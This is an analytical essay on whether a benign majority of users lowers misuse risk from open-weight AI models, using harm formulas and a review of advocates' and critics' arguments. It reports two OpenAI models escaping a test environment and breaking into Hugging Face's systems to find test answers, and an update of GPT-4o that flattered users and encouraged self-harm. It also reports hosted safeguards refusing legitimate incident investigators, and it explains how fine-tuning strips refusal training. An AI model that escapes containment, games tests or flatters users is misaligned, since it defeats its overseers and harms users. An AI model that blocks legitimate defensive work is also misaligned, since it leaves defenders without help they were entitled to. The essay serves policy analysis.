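# Does a mostly benign user base lower the misuse risk of openly released AI models?

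## What the question means and how users enter a risk estimate

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter without the developer's oversight. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss models are open-weight. Many of the best-known commercial systems, including Anthropic's Claude, are hosted models, which people can use only by sending requests to the provider's servers.

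Most people who download an open-weight model presumably want to write software, translate documents, study the model or build a product on it. A few want to defraud, hack or abuse other people, and misuse risk is the expected harm from those few. Some people take the benign majority as evidence that open release is safe. Others reply that a very small number of users does the harm, so the size of the majority is weak evidence of safety. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly the result of confusing different claims, which simple arithmetic helps to separate.

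### Open-weight and hosted models

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access to a model, from models that nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to unrestricted releases of weights, training data and code. For misuse, the most important step is making the weights downloadable. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) also draws the line there, because a developer can update filters, revoke access, watch usage patterns or shut the system down only until the weights are released. Most downloadable models come without their training data and code, and some carry restrictive licences, although people often call them "open source".

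Safeguards are training or filters that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. Hosted models combine several layers of them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical provider that trains its model to refuse and runs one classifier on every request and another on every answer. The provider also checks customers' identities, bans accounts that keep asking for dangerous help and reports the worst cases to the authorities. It pays for jailbreaks (prompts that get past the safeguards) and retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly found ones.

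Of these safeguards, only refusal training remains after an open release, because it is part of the weights. The classifiers are separate programs, and whoever runs the model can leave them off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls this trivial. Identity checks, bans and daily patches all need a provider between the user and the model.

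Refusal training is also fragile. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small set of new examples. If those examples pair harmful requests with helpful answers, the weights shift and the model stops refusing. Some developers have also tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an *International AI Safety Report* update, report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse that too. An attacker may not have to collect the examples. According to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the safety-trained model will write them itself under the right prompts. The safety organisation Concordia AI produced the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself releases open-weight models.

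Such fine-tuning produces an uncensored variant, a copy of the model that no longer refuses requests. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable defence, because the model never learns the material and nobody can reactivate it later. But a user can still supply the missing information while running the model.

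The largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to account for most of this risk at the frontier. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 report that many ordinary users have neither the skill nor the incentive to strip safeguards. They may not need the skill, though, if someone else has already published a stripped copy. Hosted models can also be misused. In tests covered by the 2025 update, sophisticated attackers with ten attempts got past their safeguards about half the time. The refusals of open models are therefore weaker only by degree, but developers can monitor and withdraw a hosted model and can do very little of either once they have released the weights.

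Casper and colleagues illustrate withdrawal with two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A few months later it released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, which it cannot withdraw in the same way because every downloaded copy keeps working. People download the model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. At the time of release, OpenAI's *gpt oss model card* warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the models for harm and that the company would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. Hugging Face can take down a model's page, which does hinder casual offenders, but a motivated person can find a copy saved or posted elsewhere.

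Monitoring fails for the same reason. A provider that hosts its model can read its logs, estimate how many customers intend harm, and close their accounts. The developer of an open-weight model sees downloads at most. Tse and colleagues suggest indirect signals, such as patterns of abuse on comparable hosted models, but concede that these do not fully make up for the missing data. So for open-weight models, the number of users and the fraction who intend harm are largely guesses.

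### Three claims about benign users

Someone who says that open release is fine because nearly everyone uses these models responsibly could mean any of three things.

- Most users are benign.
- Benign users reduce the harm that other users do.
- The benefits that benign users get or create outweigh that harm.

The claim that most users are benign concerns the benign share, the fraction of users who do not intend harm. Good usage data could settle it, and it is probably true of almost every general-purpose tool. By itself, it implies nothing about the amount of harm, which depends on how many malicious users there are and what each of them can do.

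To claim that benign users reduce the harm that other people cause is to make a causal claim, which needs a mechanism. The one usually proposed is defensive use, where people with good intentions use the model to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. Zhang notes that defenders of open release often appeal to this kind of collective defence, but doubts that the argument will hold, since an attacker needs only one working exploit while a defender has to guard everything. Tse and colleagues are more hopeful, but think that putting weights in defenders' hands lowers net risk only if the defences spread faster than open models improve and reach threat actors.

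The claim about benefits is a cost-benefit judgement. Bengio and colleagues list benefits that have little to do with crime: poorer institutions can do research they could not otherwise afford, speakers of minority languages get models that work for them, and hospitals and firms can keep sensitive data on their own machines. They conclude that, for models too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may outweigh the extra risk, depending on how much risk the decision-maker will tolerate. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a statement by a company that releases open-weight models, calls safe open-weight models public goods but also acknowledges that open models carry real misuse risks. These claims are consistent, because a release can be worth making even if it leads to more people being defrauded.

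Benign users lower misuse risk only if they reduce the harm that others do. A clinic that uses an open model to draft medical notes benefits from it but does not prevent any scams. The distinction between providing benefits and reducing harm also matters because the benefits go largely to the people who use the model, while the losses often fall on victims who have never heard of it.

### A formula for net harm

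A small model shows how the pieces fit. Let N be the number of users and m the fraction of them who are malicious. Let X be the expected loss that each malicious user causes, and b the loss that each benign user averts. There are mN malicious users, who together cause a loss of mNX. There are (1 − m)N benign users, who together avert (1 − m)Nb. Subtracting one from the other gives

**Net harm = N[mX − (1 − m)b]**

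The left-hand part of the bracket is standard in risk analysis. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. The number of attackers is mN, and the other three factors together make up X. Clymer and colleagues similarly multiply the expected number of attempts by the damage per success and by a probability of success that depends on how long the attacker persists. Neither calculation includes the benign share, and an analyst who can estimate the number of attackers directly does not need it.

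This is why a low percentage of malicious users can mislead. Suppose that a model has 1 million users, 1% of them malicious, and that its successor has 100 million users, 0.1% of them malicious. The number of malicious users rises from 10,000 to 100,000, even though their share falls by a factor of ten. The table adds a loss of $50,000 for each malicious user. The numbers in the table and in the examples that follow are illustrative, not estimates of a real model's users.

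| Users (N) | Malicious fraction (m) | Malicious users (mN) | Loss they cause (mNX) | Break-even b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 10,000 | $500 million | about $505 |
| 100 million | 0.1% | 100,000 | $5 billion | about $50 |

The last column gives the value of b at which net harm is zero. Setting the bracket to zero and solving for b gives b = mX/(1 − m). With m = 0.001 and X = $50,000, b is $50 divided by 0.999, so each benign user must avert about $50 of loss for the release to leave total harm unchanged.

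Which model does less net harm depends on the value of b. If benign users avert nothing (b = 0), the larger model is ten times as harmful as the smaller one. If each averts $10, the smaller model does about $490 million of net harm and the larger one about $4 billion. But if each averts $100, the smaller model still does about $400 million of net harm, while the larger one reduces harm by about $5 billion. For a given number of malicious users, then, a higher benign share reduces net harm only by adding more people who might avert some, so it makes no difference when b is zero.

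The average loss per malicious user matters just as much as the benign share. If one user in 10 million uses a model to cause $100 billion of harm, perhaps through a pandemic or an attack on infrastructure, and all other users are harmless, the benign share is 99.99999%, far higher than in either row of the table. Yet the break-even value of b is about $10,000, some 200 times the $50 of the earlier example. With 100 million users, the benign ones would have to avert about $1 trillion of harm in total. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that puts the damage from all cybercrime in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so by that estimate even eliminating cybercrime would not avert enough harm to break even.

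Here, b covers only averted loss. It can be widened to include time saved, research done and products built, and the formula then assesses whether benefits outweigh harm. That is a legitimate calculation, but a negative total no longer means that misuse has fallen. It is easy to switch from the narrow b to the wide one partway through an argument, usually without meaning to, and this changes the question being answered.

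The average contribution of a benign user, b, is not necessarily positive. Clymer and colleagues point out that people with no intention of misusing a model may find and share jailbreaks, which novices who do intend harm can then use. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), an essay on open-weight policy, cites evidence that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for another purpose. If they publish the weakened model, an attacker has slightly less work to do. The value of b could also shrink as the number of users, N, grows, because once one user has found and reported a software flaw, others who find it avert no further harm.

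### The chance of at least one catastrophe

For ordinary fraud the expected total is a reasonable thing to look at. For a harm so large that a single instance would dominate everything else, people often want to know the chance that it happens at all. Let q be the probability that a randomly chosen user causes such a catastrophe. The probability that this user does not is 1 − q. If users act independently, the probability that none of N users does is (1 − q) multiplied by itself N times, and the chance of at least one catastrophic user is whatever remains:

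**Chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − q)^N**

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) applies similar reasoning to the survival of civilizations. It warns that few people have so far been able to end a technical civilization, but that biotechnology could raise that number to thousands or millions.

Suppose the chance q that a randomly chosen user causes a catastrophe is 1 in 100 million. This would be the case if, for instance, 0.1% of users were malicious and one malicious user in 100,000 succeeded. With 1 million users, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1%. With 100 million users, it is about 63%. (The expected number of catastrophic users in the larger population is exactly one, but sometimes there are several and sometimes none.) The risk differs by a factor of more than 60, although 99.9% of users are benign in both populations.

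A smaller malicious fraction reduces the risk here, but not enough to offset the growth in users. If the fraction drops to 0.01% while the user base grows from 1 million to 100 million, q falls to 1 in a billion and the chance of catastrophe is a little under 10%. That is far below 63%, but still nearly ten times the risk in the small population with the higher malicious fraction.

Benign users cannot offset a catastrophe in this formula by doing small amounts of good elsewhere, because there is no b to subtract. They can only change q or the size of the loss when somebody succeeds. Clymer and colleagues likewise treat society's defences as lowering either the probability that an attempt succeeds or the damage if it does. If defensive work by benign users halved q, the chance of a catastrophe with 100 million users would drop from 63% to about 39%. That large gain would come from the defensive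 work, so benign users who did none would not contribute to it.

### What the formulas assume

Both formulas are simplifications, and the at-least-one formula depends heavily on independence. Clymer and colleagues also assume independence in their model, along with a fixed number of attempts spread evenly over the year, and they acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false. Uncensored variants of open-weight models undermine the independence assumption. One competent team can strip a model's safeguards and post the result, which gives thousands of people with no technical skill the same unsafe tool and raises their chances of success together. If q stays the same on average, this link makes it somewhat less likely that any catastrophe happens, but more likely that catastrophes come in clusters. In practice q would rise, because the purpose of the variant is to raise it.

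A hosted provider has some protection against such a jump. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, which uses made-up parameters, a jailbreak that works on every request suddenly appears. Risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level because attackers need time to finish their attempts. A provider that can repair its safeguards or restrict access within one month keeps the risk below that level. The developer of an open-weight model cannot restrict access to it after release.

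The formulas also treat m, the malicious fraction, as fixed. A capable model may increase it by making an attack feasible for someone who would never have tried it. In Murray and colleagues' models, AI can raise the number of attackers as well as what each one achieves. They found that no single factor drove the increase in risk and that all four contributed across the scenarios. They also asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the factors for one scenario. The experts' answers varied much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers and the size of the damage, than on probabilities of success. The inputs that matter most to mN and X are therefore among those that specialists find hardest to estimate.

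Finally, the arithmetic leaves out users who move to an open-weight model from hosted ones. If a provider bans 1,000 fraudsters and they all download an open model, that model gains 1,000 malicious users, although the world has no more fraudsters than before. The risk added by the release depends on what those fraudsters would have done without it. Movement can also make the benign share misleadingly reassuring. If 10 million harmless customers leave a hosted service for an open model, the malicious share of the open model's users falls, but the number of malicious users stays the same.

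## The view that a benign majority makes release safer

People who hold this view claim that the good users of open-weight models reduce the harm that the bad ones do. They usually argue that good people far outnumber bad people, so if everyone has the same tools, defense will prevail over attack. The best-known statements of this argument date from 2023 and 2024, and it returned in the summer of 2026 with more detail and far more corporate support.

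### Howard, LeCun and Zuckerberg

Jeremy Howard (2023) put the view most plainly in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, was answering a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models. He accepted that some people would use powerful open models to hurt others or enrich themselves, but wrote that "most people are not Bad Guys" and that most "will use these models to create, and to protect". He asked readers whether they would feel safer if the world's top academics in cybersecurity, bioweapons and social engineering were all working with AI and sharing their results than if a handful of people at one company had it. This example is about specialists, although the claim it follows is about most people.

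Much of the essay is about power. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that people will never do harm with a general-purpose model, just as nobody can guarantee this for a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee has to limit the public to a narrow service instead of the model itself. The company's own staff still have the full model, and anyone rich or ruthless enough will train one or steal one. Howard would rather regulate risky applications and hold people liable for misuse. In April 2024 he was still calling for rules on the use of AI in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, according to a quotation on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. That year his company, Answer.AI, released free software for fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on a desktop computer with two gaming graphics cards.

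Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the argument from numbers in June 2023, a few weeks before Howard. The Hub, a Canadian news site, asked him whether powerful AI would help people who want to do horrible things. LeCun agreed that this was a danger, but said that the good people were "considerably more numerous and well-funded" and would have more powerful AI. He pointed to social networks, which already used AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech. In that example, though, a few large companies provide the protection, using their own systems.

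Business Insider reported in December 2023 that he also argued criminals would need 2,000 hidden GPUs (the chips that run AI models), money and talent. Those requirements are a real obstacle to training a large model from scratch, but much less of one to downloading a finished model and fine-tuning it, as Howard's desktop software shows.

The journalist Billy Perrigo asked LeCun in February 2024 what would happen if someone deliberately built a malicious AI. LeCun replied that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", and that smarter, good AIs would take down the bad ones, as police and armies do. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open models. LeCun answered that plenty of Americans own very powerful weapons, which he called a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI. The police analogy does not really support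 the argument that a benign majority makes release safer, because police officers are a small minority who keep order by having better equipment, organisation and legal powers than criminals. LeCun has since left Meta, partly over talk of restricting publications, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He now works on a different kind of AI at AMI Labs and still campaigns for open models.

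Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an open letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", in July 2024. Time reported that he considered most safety concerns about open release unfounded and presented Meta's strategy as a way to democratise AI. According to TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*, he responded to the worry about bad actors by arguing that more people looking at a model would find more of its flaws. He also gave the business reason that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system.

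Zuckerberg's position has changed twice since then. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", which Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, read as a possible retreat. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a manifesto dated 10 August 2026, he promised to resume releasing "some" open models. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported a release the same day.

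### The argument in 2026

The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, gives more specific reasons to expect defenders to win. He argues that defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more GPUs. They also control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. In his view, defenders also have more to gain, because a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation by traditional means, while defenders are losing and have strong reason to adopt new tools quickly. Saxe adds that AI for social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) had been widely available for a few years without transforming what attackers do.

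The advantages Saxe lists lead him to recommend making the best cyber capabilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring and rapid response to abuse, because attackers are unlikely to rely on services where dedicated teams watch for them. He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, mainly because he fears that democracies will otherwise run much of their infrastructure on models under the indirect control of the Chinese government. He concedes that such releases can give attackers "more capability in the shadows" but considers the supply-chain risk much greater. Someone could therefore accept Saxe's argument about the number of defenders and still prefer to keep the weights closed.

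Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, has a better example of defenders who needed open weights. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the tests they were taking. Hugging Face's staff stopped the intrusion and tried to analyse it with hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own machines, which also kept the sensitive data in-house. Delangue concluded on X that "secrecy is not the answer" and that all defenders, "not just a few selected ones", need more powerful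 models without restrictions.

This is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can hinder legitimate defence, but it isn't evidence about benign majorities. One professional security team carried out the defence, and the result would have been the same if nobody else had downloaded GLM-5.2.

Days later, a group of technology companies published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 initial signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the security company CrowdStrike. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) puts the total at 235 signatories by 2 August. The signatories grant that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions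 are hard to trace. They argue that defenders nevertheless need models comparable to those that attackers use, that many teams will find and fix more vulnerabilities than a few would, and that reliance on a handful of closed models creates single points of failure. They never argue from the share of users who mean well, and when they appeal to numbers, they mean the numbers of researchers, developers and security teams.

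Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a separate statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever seeking a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the letter on competition and customers' control, but not with the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely that attackers would benefit more, and wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to settle the question case by case.

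Many of these positions match the commercial interests of those who hold them. Axios pointed out that Nvidia profits from any additional model that needs its chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they control. OpenAI's record is especially mixed. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the company as sharing Anthropic's critical stance. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warning on 17 August, after the company had signed, that open-weight models with near-frontier cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". So the long list of signatories is weak evidence that the letter's security argument is right.

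### How good users could protect other people

The view relies on four mechanisms: defensive use, public scrutiny of the model, social norms and reporting among users, and a counterweight to concentrated power. These affect different parts of the net-harm formula, N[mX − (1 − m)b], where N is the number of users, m is the malicious fraction, X is the loss each malicious user causes, and b is the loss each benign user prevents.

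Defensive use raises b. (An analyst could instead record a repaired software flaw as a fall in X, since attacks now succeed less often, but should not count it twice.) In a thought experiment in his manifesto, Zuckerberg claims that if only one person had a superintelligent AI for cybersecurity, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, all systems would be more secure than today because the AIs would harden and update them. The second claim assumes that the people who run vulnerable systems would actually use their AIs to harden them. More users help only if, before attackers arrive, they find flaws that others have missed or protect machines that nobody else is protecting.

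Public scrutiny works on X by making the model itself harder to misuse. Howard and the signatories of the 2026 letter both take the idea from open-source software, where outsiders can read the code and report its flaws. Zuckerberg's fuller explanation is that more people can find vulnerabilities and harden the system, and everyone can then easily upgrade to the most secure version. The comparison with models fails at the upgrade step, because people who run web servers want the repaired version, while someone using a model for fraud would rather keep one that does not refuse, and can do so indefinitely.

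The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and that the model refused none of them. This is the kind of outside scrutiny that the letter's signatories hope for. Z.AI can use the result to improve its hosted service and its next model, but not to change the copies that people already have. For scrutiny to lower X by much, researchers would have to find safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and developers would have to build them in before release. A few hundred capable researchers might find such safeguards, but millions of additional users who never examine the model would contribute little to that work.

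Social norms could lower m by deterring people from trying, and early reports of offenders could lower X. Advocates of open models seldom spell this mechanism out, but it fits their view of human nature. Howard cites sociologists' work on "elite panic", the tendency of people in authority to assume wrongly that the public will behave badly in a disaster. Norms and reporting are the only mechanism that depends on the share of users who are benign, rather than on the number doing something useful. If nearly everyone in a forum is honest, a person who asks for help with a scam is more likely to be dealt with by a moderator than to find someone willing to help.

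For that to happen, however, users have to see what others are doing. Nobody sees what a person does with a model on a home computer, and people who intend harm can gather in their own forums, where few members are benign. Reporting also works only if someone can act on the report, and a person who runs downloaded weights has no account to close.

The argument about concentrated power concerns potential wrongdoers other than the released model's users. Howard, LeCun and Zuckerberg all fear that a few companies or governments with exclusive control of powerful AI would dominate everyone else. In a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun called this a much bigger danger than everything else. The formula omits this danger because it includes only harm done by the model's users. One could subtract a further term, g, for the loss that release prevents by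 weakening would-be monopolists. The size of g would depend on how many independent organisations can run a competitive model, and hardly at all on whether 99% or 99.9% of users are benign.

Scott Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, takes this benefit seriously in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He thinks open weights could decide whether people enter an AI-dominated future as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". He would be shocked if defenders used open models well enough to prevent even a small disaster, but he would let them try, because he expects the first serious attacks to be survivable and governments to clamp down afterwards. This is a reason to tolerate some extra misuse for the sake of freedom. It also depends on the clampdown working, but a ban would not recall copies that criminals already have.

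Zuckerberg wants superintelligence spread widely so that people can check one another. Yet his argument that criminals will not benefit depends on unequal power. He says that police and armies have more weapons and intelligence than criminals, and that defenders will have more computing power to run the same models, and sometimes better models too. The two ideas are compatible if the state ends up stronger than any criminal but still weak enough for citizens to restrain. Whether open release leads to that balance depends on who owns the computing power, which we cannot learn by counting well-meaning users.

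### Most benign users do no protective work

One objection is that a benign majority protects people only if its members do something protective. Most benign users presumably want help with an essay, a spreadsheet or code that has nothing to do with security.

In the earlier example of 100 million users, 99.9% of them benign, the break-even value of b was about $50. If only one benign user in 1,000 does any protective work, each of those users has to avert about $50,000 in harm to break even. If another 100 million people then download the model to write emails, the benign share rises to 99.95%, but net harm stays the same because the numbers of attackers and defenders have not changed.

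Defenders of the view can reply that a small body of well-equipped people is enough. One engineer who repairs a flaw in a widely used program can protect everyone who installs the repair, including people who have never used an AI model. This is a strong reply, and in security it is often true. Delangue makes a version of it when he says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. If D is the number of defenders and v the average loss that each of them averts, the formula becomes

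**Net harm = mNX − Dv**

In the example, malicious users cause $5 billion of loss. A thousand defenders would offset that loss if each prevented $5 million of damage, which is conceivable for people who maintain very widely used software.

But this calculation no longer includes the benign share of users. It depends on the number of attackers (mN), what each of them can do, and whether a particular group of defenders has access to the code, the authority to change it and enough computing power to search it thoroughly. Saxe's best points are about such defenders rather than the typical person who downloads a model.

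The reply also leaves open whether these defenders need open weights. Saxe would serve many of them through monitored closed models. Zuckerberg proposes that AI companies give the government early versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can harden critical systems before the public gets access. Such a head start for a select few would seem unnecessary if wide access already favoured defence. The Hugging Face case supports open weights, since its team could not get the help it needed from hosted models and had good reason to keep its data on its own systems. A provider could exempt vetted security teams from its filters, but small organisations might never get through the vetting, and Delangue's insistence on "all defenders" is most persuasive in their case.

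The number of defenders does matter for putting defences in place, because thousands of separate organisations have to install each repair. Zuckerberg argues that giving people cyber capabilities is how to secure this "long tail of systems". The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, who calls Delangue's claim about millions of attacks overstated, said a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The relevant figure is the fraction of potential victims who have working protection, and harmless use of the same model by students and novelists does not protect a hospital with an overstretched IT department.

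In biology, the defenders are different people. Amodei worries that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute even when everything goes well. The people who could shorten that delay work in laboratories, factories and regulatory agencies. Zuckerberg's own proposals for biological risk include controlling the production and distribution of dangerous materials and approving new treatments faster. Governments could do both whether or not anyone releases another open model.

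## The view that a few dangerous users decide the risk

Some people judge a model's risk by its most dangerous user instead of its typical one. They argue that if one person could use the model to kill a very large number of people, it hardly matters whether 99% or 99.999% of the others are benign. On this view, the risk depends on whether any user would try and whether the model would help them enough to succeed. The argument is older than the dispute about open weights, and its best-known version is about technology in general.

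### Bostrom's apocalyptic residual

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that nobody has drawn one yet to luck. A ball can't be put back once drawn, because people can't un-invent a technology.

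Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which any science student could have built an atomic bomb from household materials. He thinks people would have destroyed many cities, even though hardly anyone wants to. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of fissile material, which is so difficult to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons.

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for actors who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He assumes that any randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting mass destruction, whether out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity. He says it "almost follows from the law of large numbers" that a large enough population will include someone who does. The damage then depends on how many of these actors have the means to cause it. At present very few do, because so few people have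 the means at all.

The more one weapon destroys, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines a world in which a team of five semi-skilled people would need a year to build one small nuclear device. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead spend the year making a disease agent that kills billions after a single release, he expects civilisation to fall within a few years, because only one group has to succeed. The formula for the chance of at least one catastrophe describes this situation, in which good deeds elsewhere cannot cancel the loss.

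Bostrom considers four ways to reduce the risk: restricting technology, changing the range of human motives, making policing much more effective, and strengthening global governance. He sees only limited promise in the first two. A rise in the benign share of a model's users would be a small change in motives, and he would not count on it because even a large change can leave many dangerous people. If 1,000 people would use a weapon that can destroy a city, and a campaign dissuades 90% of them, 100 people would still use it.

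The law of large numbers supports only part of this argument. It makes it likely that some people in a large population have the motive, but they also need the skill, patience and secrecy to carry out the plan. Suppose that one in a million of a model's 100 million users, or 100 people, wants mass destruction. If one user in 1,000 has the necessary skill, and skill is unrelated to motive, the expected number with both is 0.1. If the model raises the skilled fraction to one in ten, the expected number is 10. The benign share is 99.9999% in both cases, so the change comes entirely from what the model enables people to do. The expected numbers would be lower if the people with the motive tended to be disorganised or unwell, and higher if they were unusually determined.

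Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson was more sceptical. In his reply, *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he doubted that technology is moving towards cheap mass destruction and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

### The application to open-weight models

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues applied similar reasoning to AI in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They accepted that open release had brought large net benefits for most software, but argued that the risks of opening some highly capable models they expected soon could be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. They recommended that developers not open such models, at least initially, and look for other ways to share them.

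By 2025, companies could no longer be sure that the dangerous model was only hypothetical. According to Bengio and colleagues (2026), several developers added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A developer who got the same test results for an open-weight model could not rely on filters or account bans. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are only 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, and conclude that these models could soon cross the same thresholds.

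Zhang concludes that because nobody can undo a release, developers should specify in advance which attackers they are worried about, according to technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. A test with undergraduates reveals little about what a well-funded group could do in three years. Zhang also quotes the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

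Like the cyberattack models described earlier, risk models for terrorism do not include the share of users who are benign. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* divides the risk into six parameters, including the number of actors with both intent and resources, their technical and operational success, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of people who would then die. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses only the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity of a successful attack. It concludes that more frequent wars among lesser powers would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, partly because AI capabilities would spread to more groups. Such a war could multiply the number of dangerous users without noticeably changing the percentage who are benign.

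People who hold this view can still fully count the benefits to everyone else. A post on the forum LessWrong, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, does so for models with dangerous biological capabilities. It puts the expected damage from their open release at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, which implies about 100,000 expected deaths a year. To compensate, open weights would have to raise GDP by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than a hosted release of the same model would. The post expresses doubt that they would, but allows that open weights might help with larger problems later. The comparison with a hosted release matters because most benign users could still use the model if the developer kept the weights private.

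The estimate of 100,000 deaths is a judgement, since no comparable event has happened. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes dangerous AI capabilities as a low-probability but high-impact risk. One respondent commented that the spread of open models and help to novices increase "tail risk", the risk of rare extreme events. So the argument depends on how much of the total harm comes from such events.

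### Why an average can mislead

Harm is heavy-tailed when its rare largest events account for much of the total. Terrorism is a well-studied case. Aaron Clauset, Maxwell Young and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, analysed attacks worldwide since 1968 and found that their severity follows a power law. If x is the number of deaths in an attack, then among the deadlier attacks

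**Probability of x deaths ∝ x^(−α), with α ≈ 2.4**

The chance that an attack kills at least x people then falls in proportion to x^(−1.4). Attacks that kill at least 1,000 people are therefore about 25 times as rare as those that kill at least 100, because 10^1.4 is about 25. If attack sizes followed a bell curve, as people's heights roughly do, attacks ten times the typical size would essentially never happen.

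The table applies this formula to attacks with at least 10 deaths. The percentages are calculated from the formula, not from a count of real attacks.

| Deaths in the attack | Share of attacks | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 100% | 100% |
| 100 or more | 4% | 40% |
| 1,000 or more | 0.16% | 16% |
| 10,000 or more | 0.006% | 6% |

Half of these attacks would kill about 16 people or fewer, but the average would be 35 deaths. If an analyst has records of 100 such attacks, there is an 85% chance that none of them killed 1,000 or more people, so the analyst's average will probably omit the attacks responsible for a sixth of expected deaths. If the records include one, the average will be far too high. With an exponent of 2 or less, the average would keep rising as more records came in.

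The same problem affects X, the expected loss per malicious user. If harm from AI misuse is heavy-tailed, the average loss in the cases recorded so far will probably be lower than X, and by an unknown amount.

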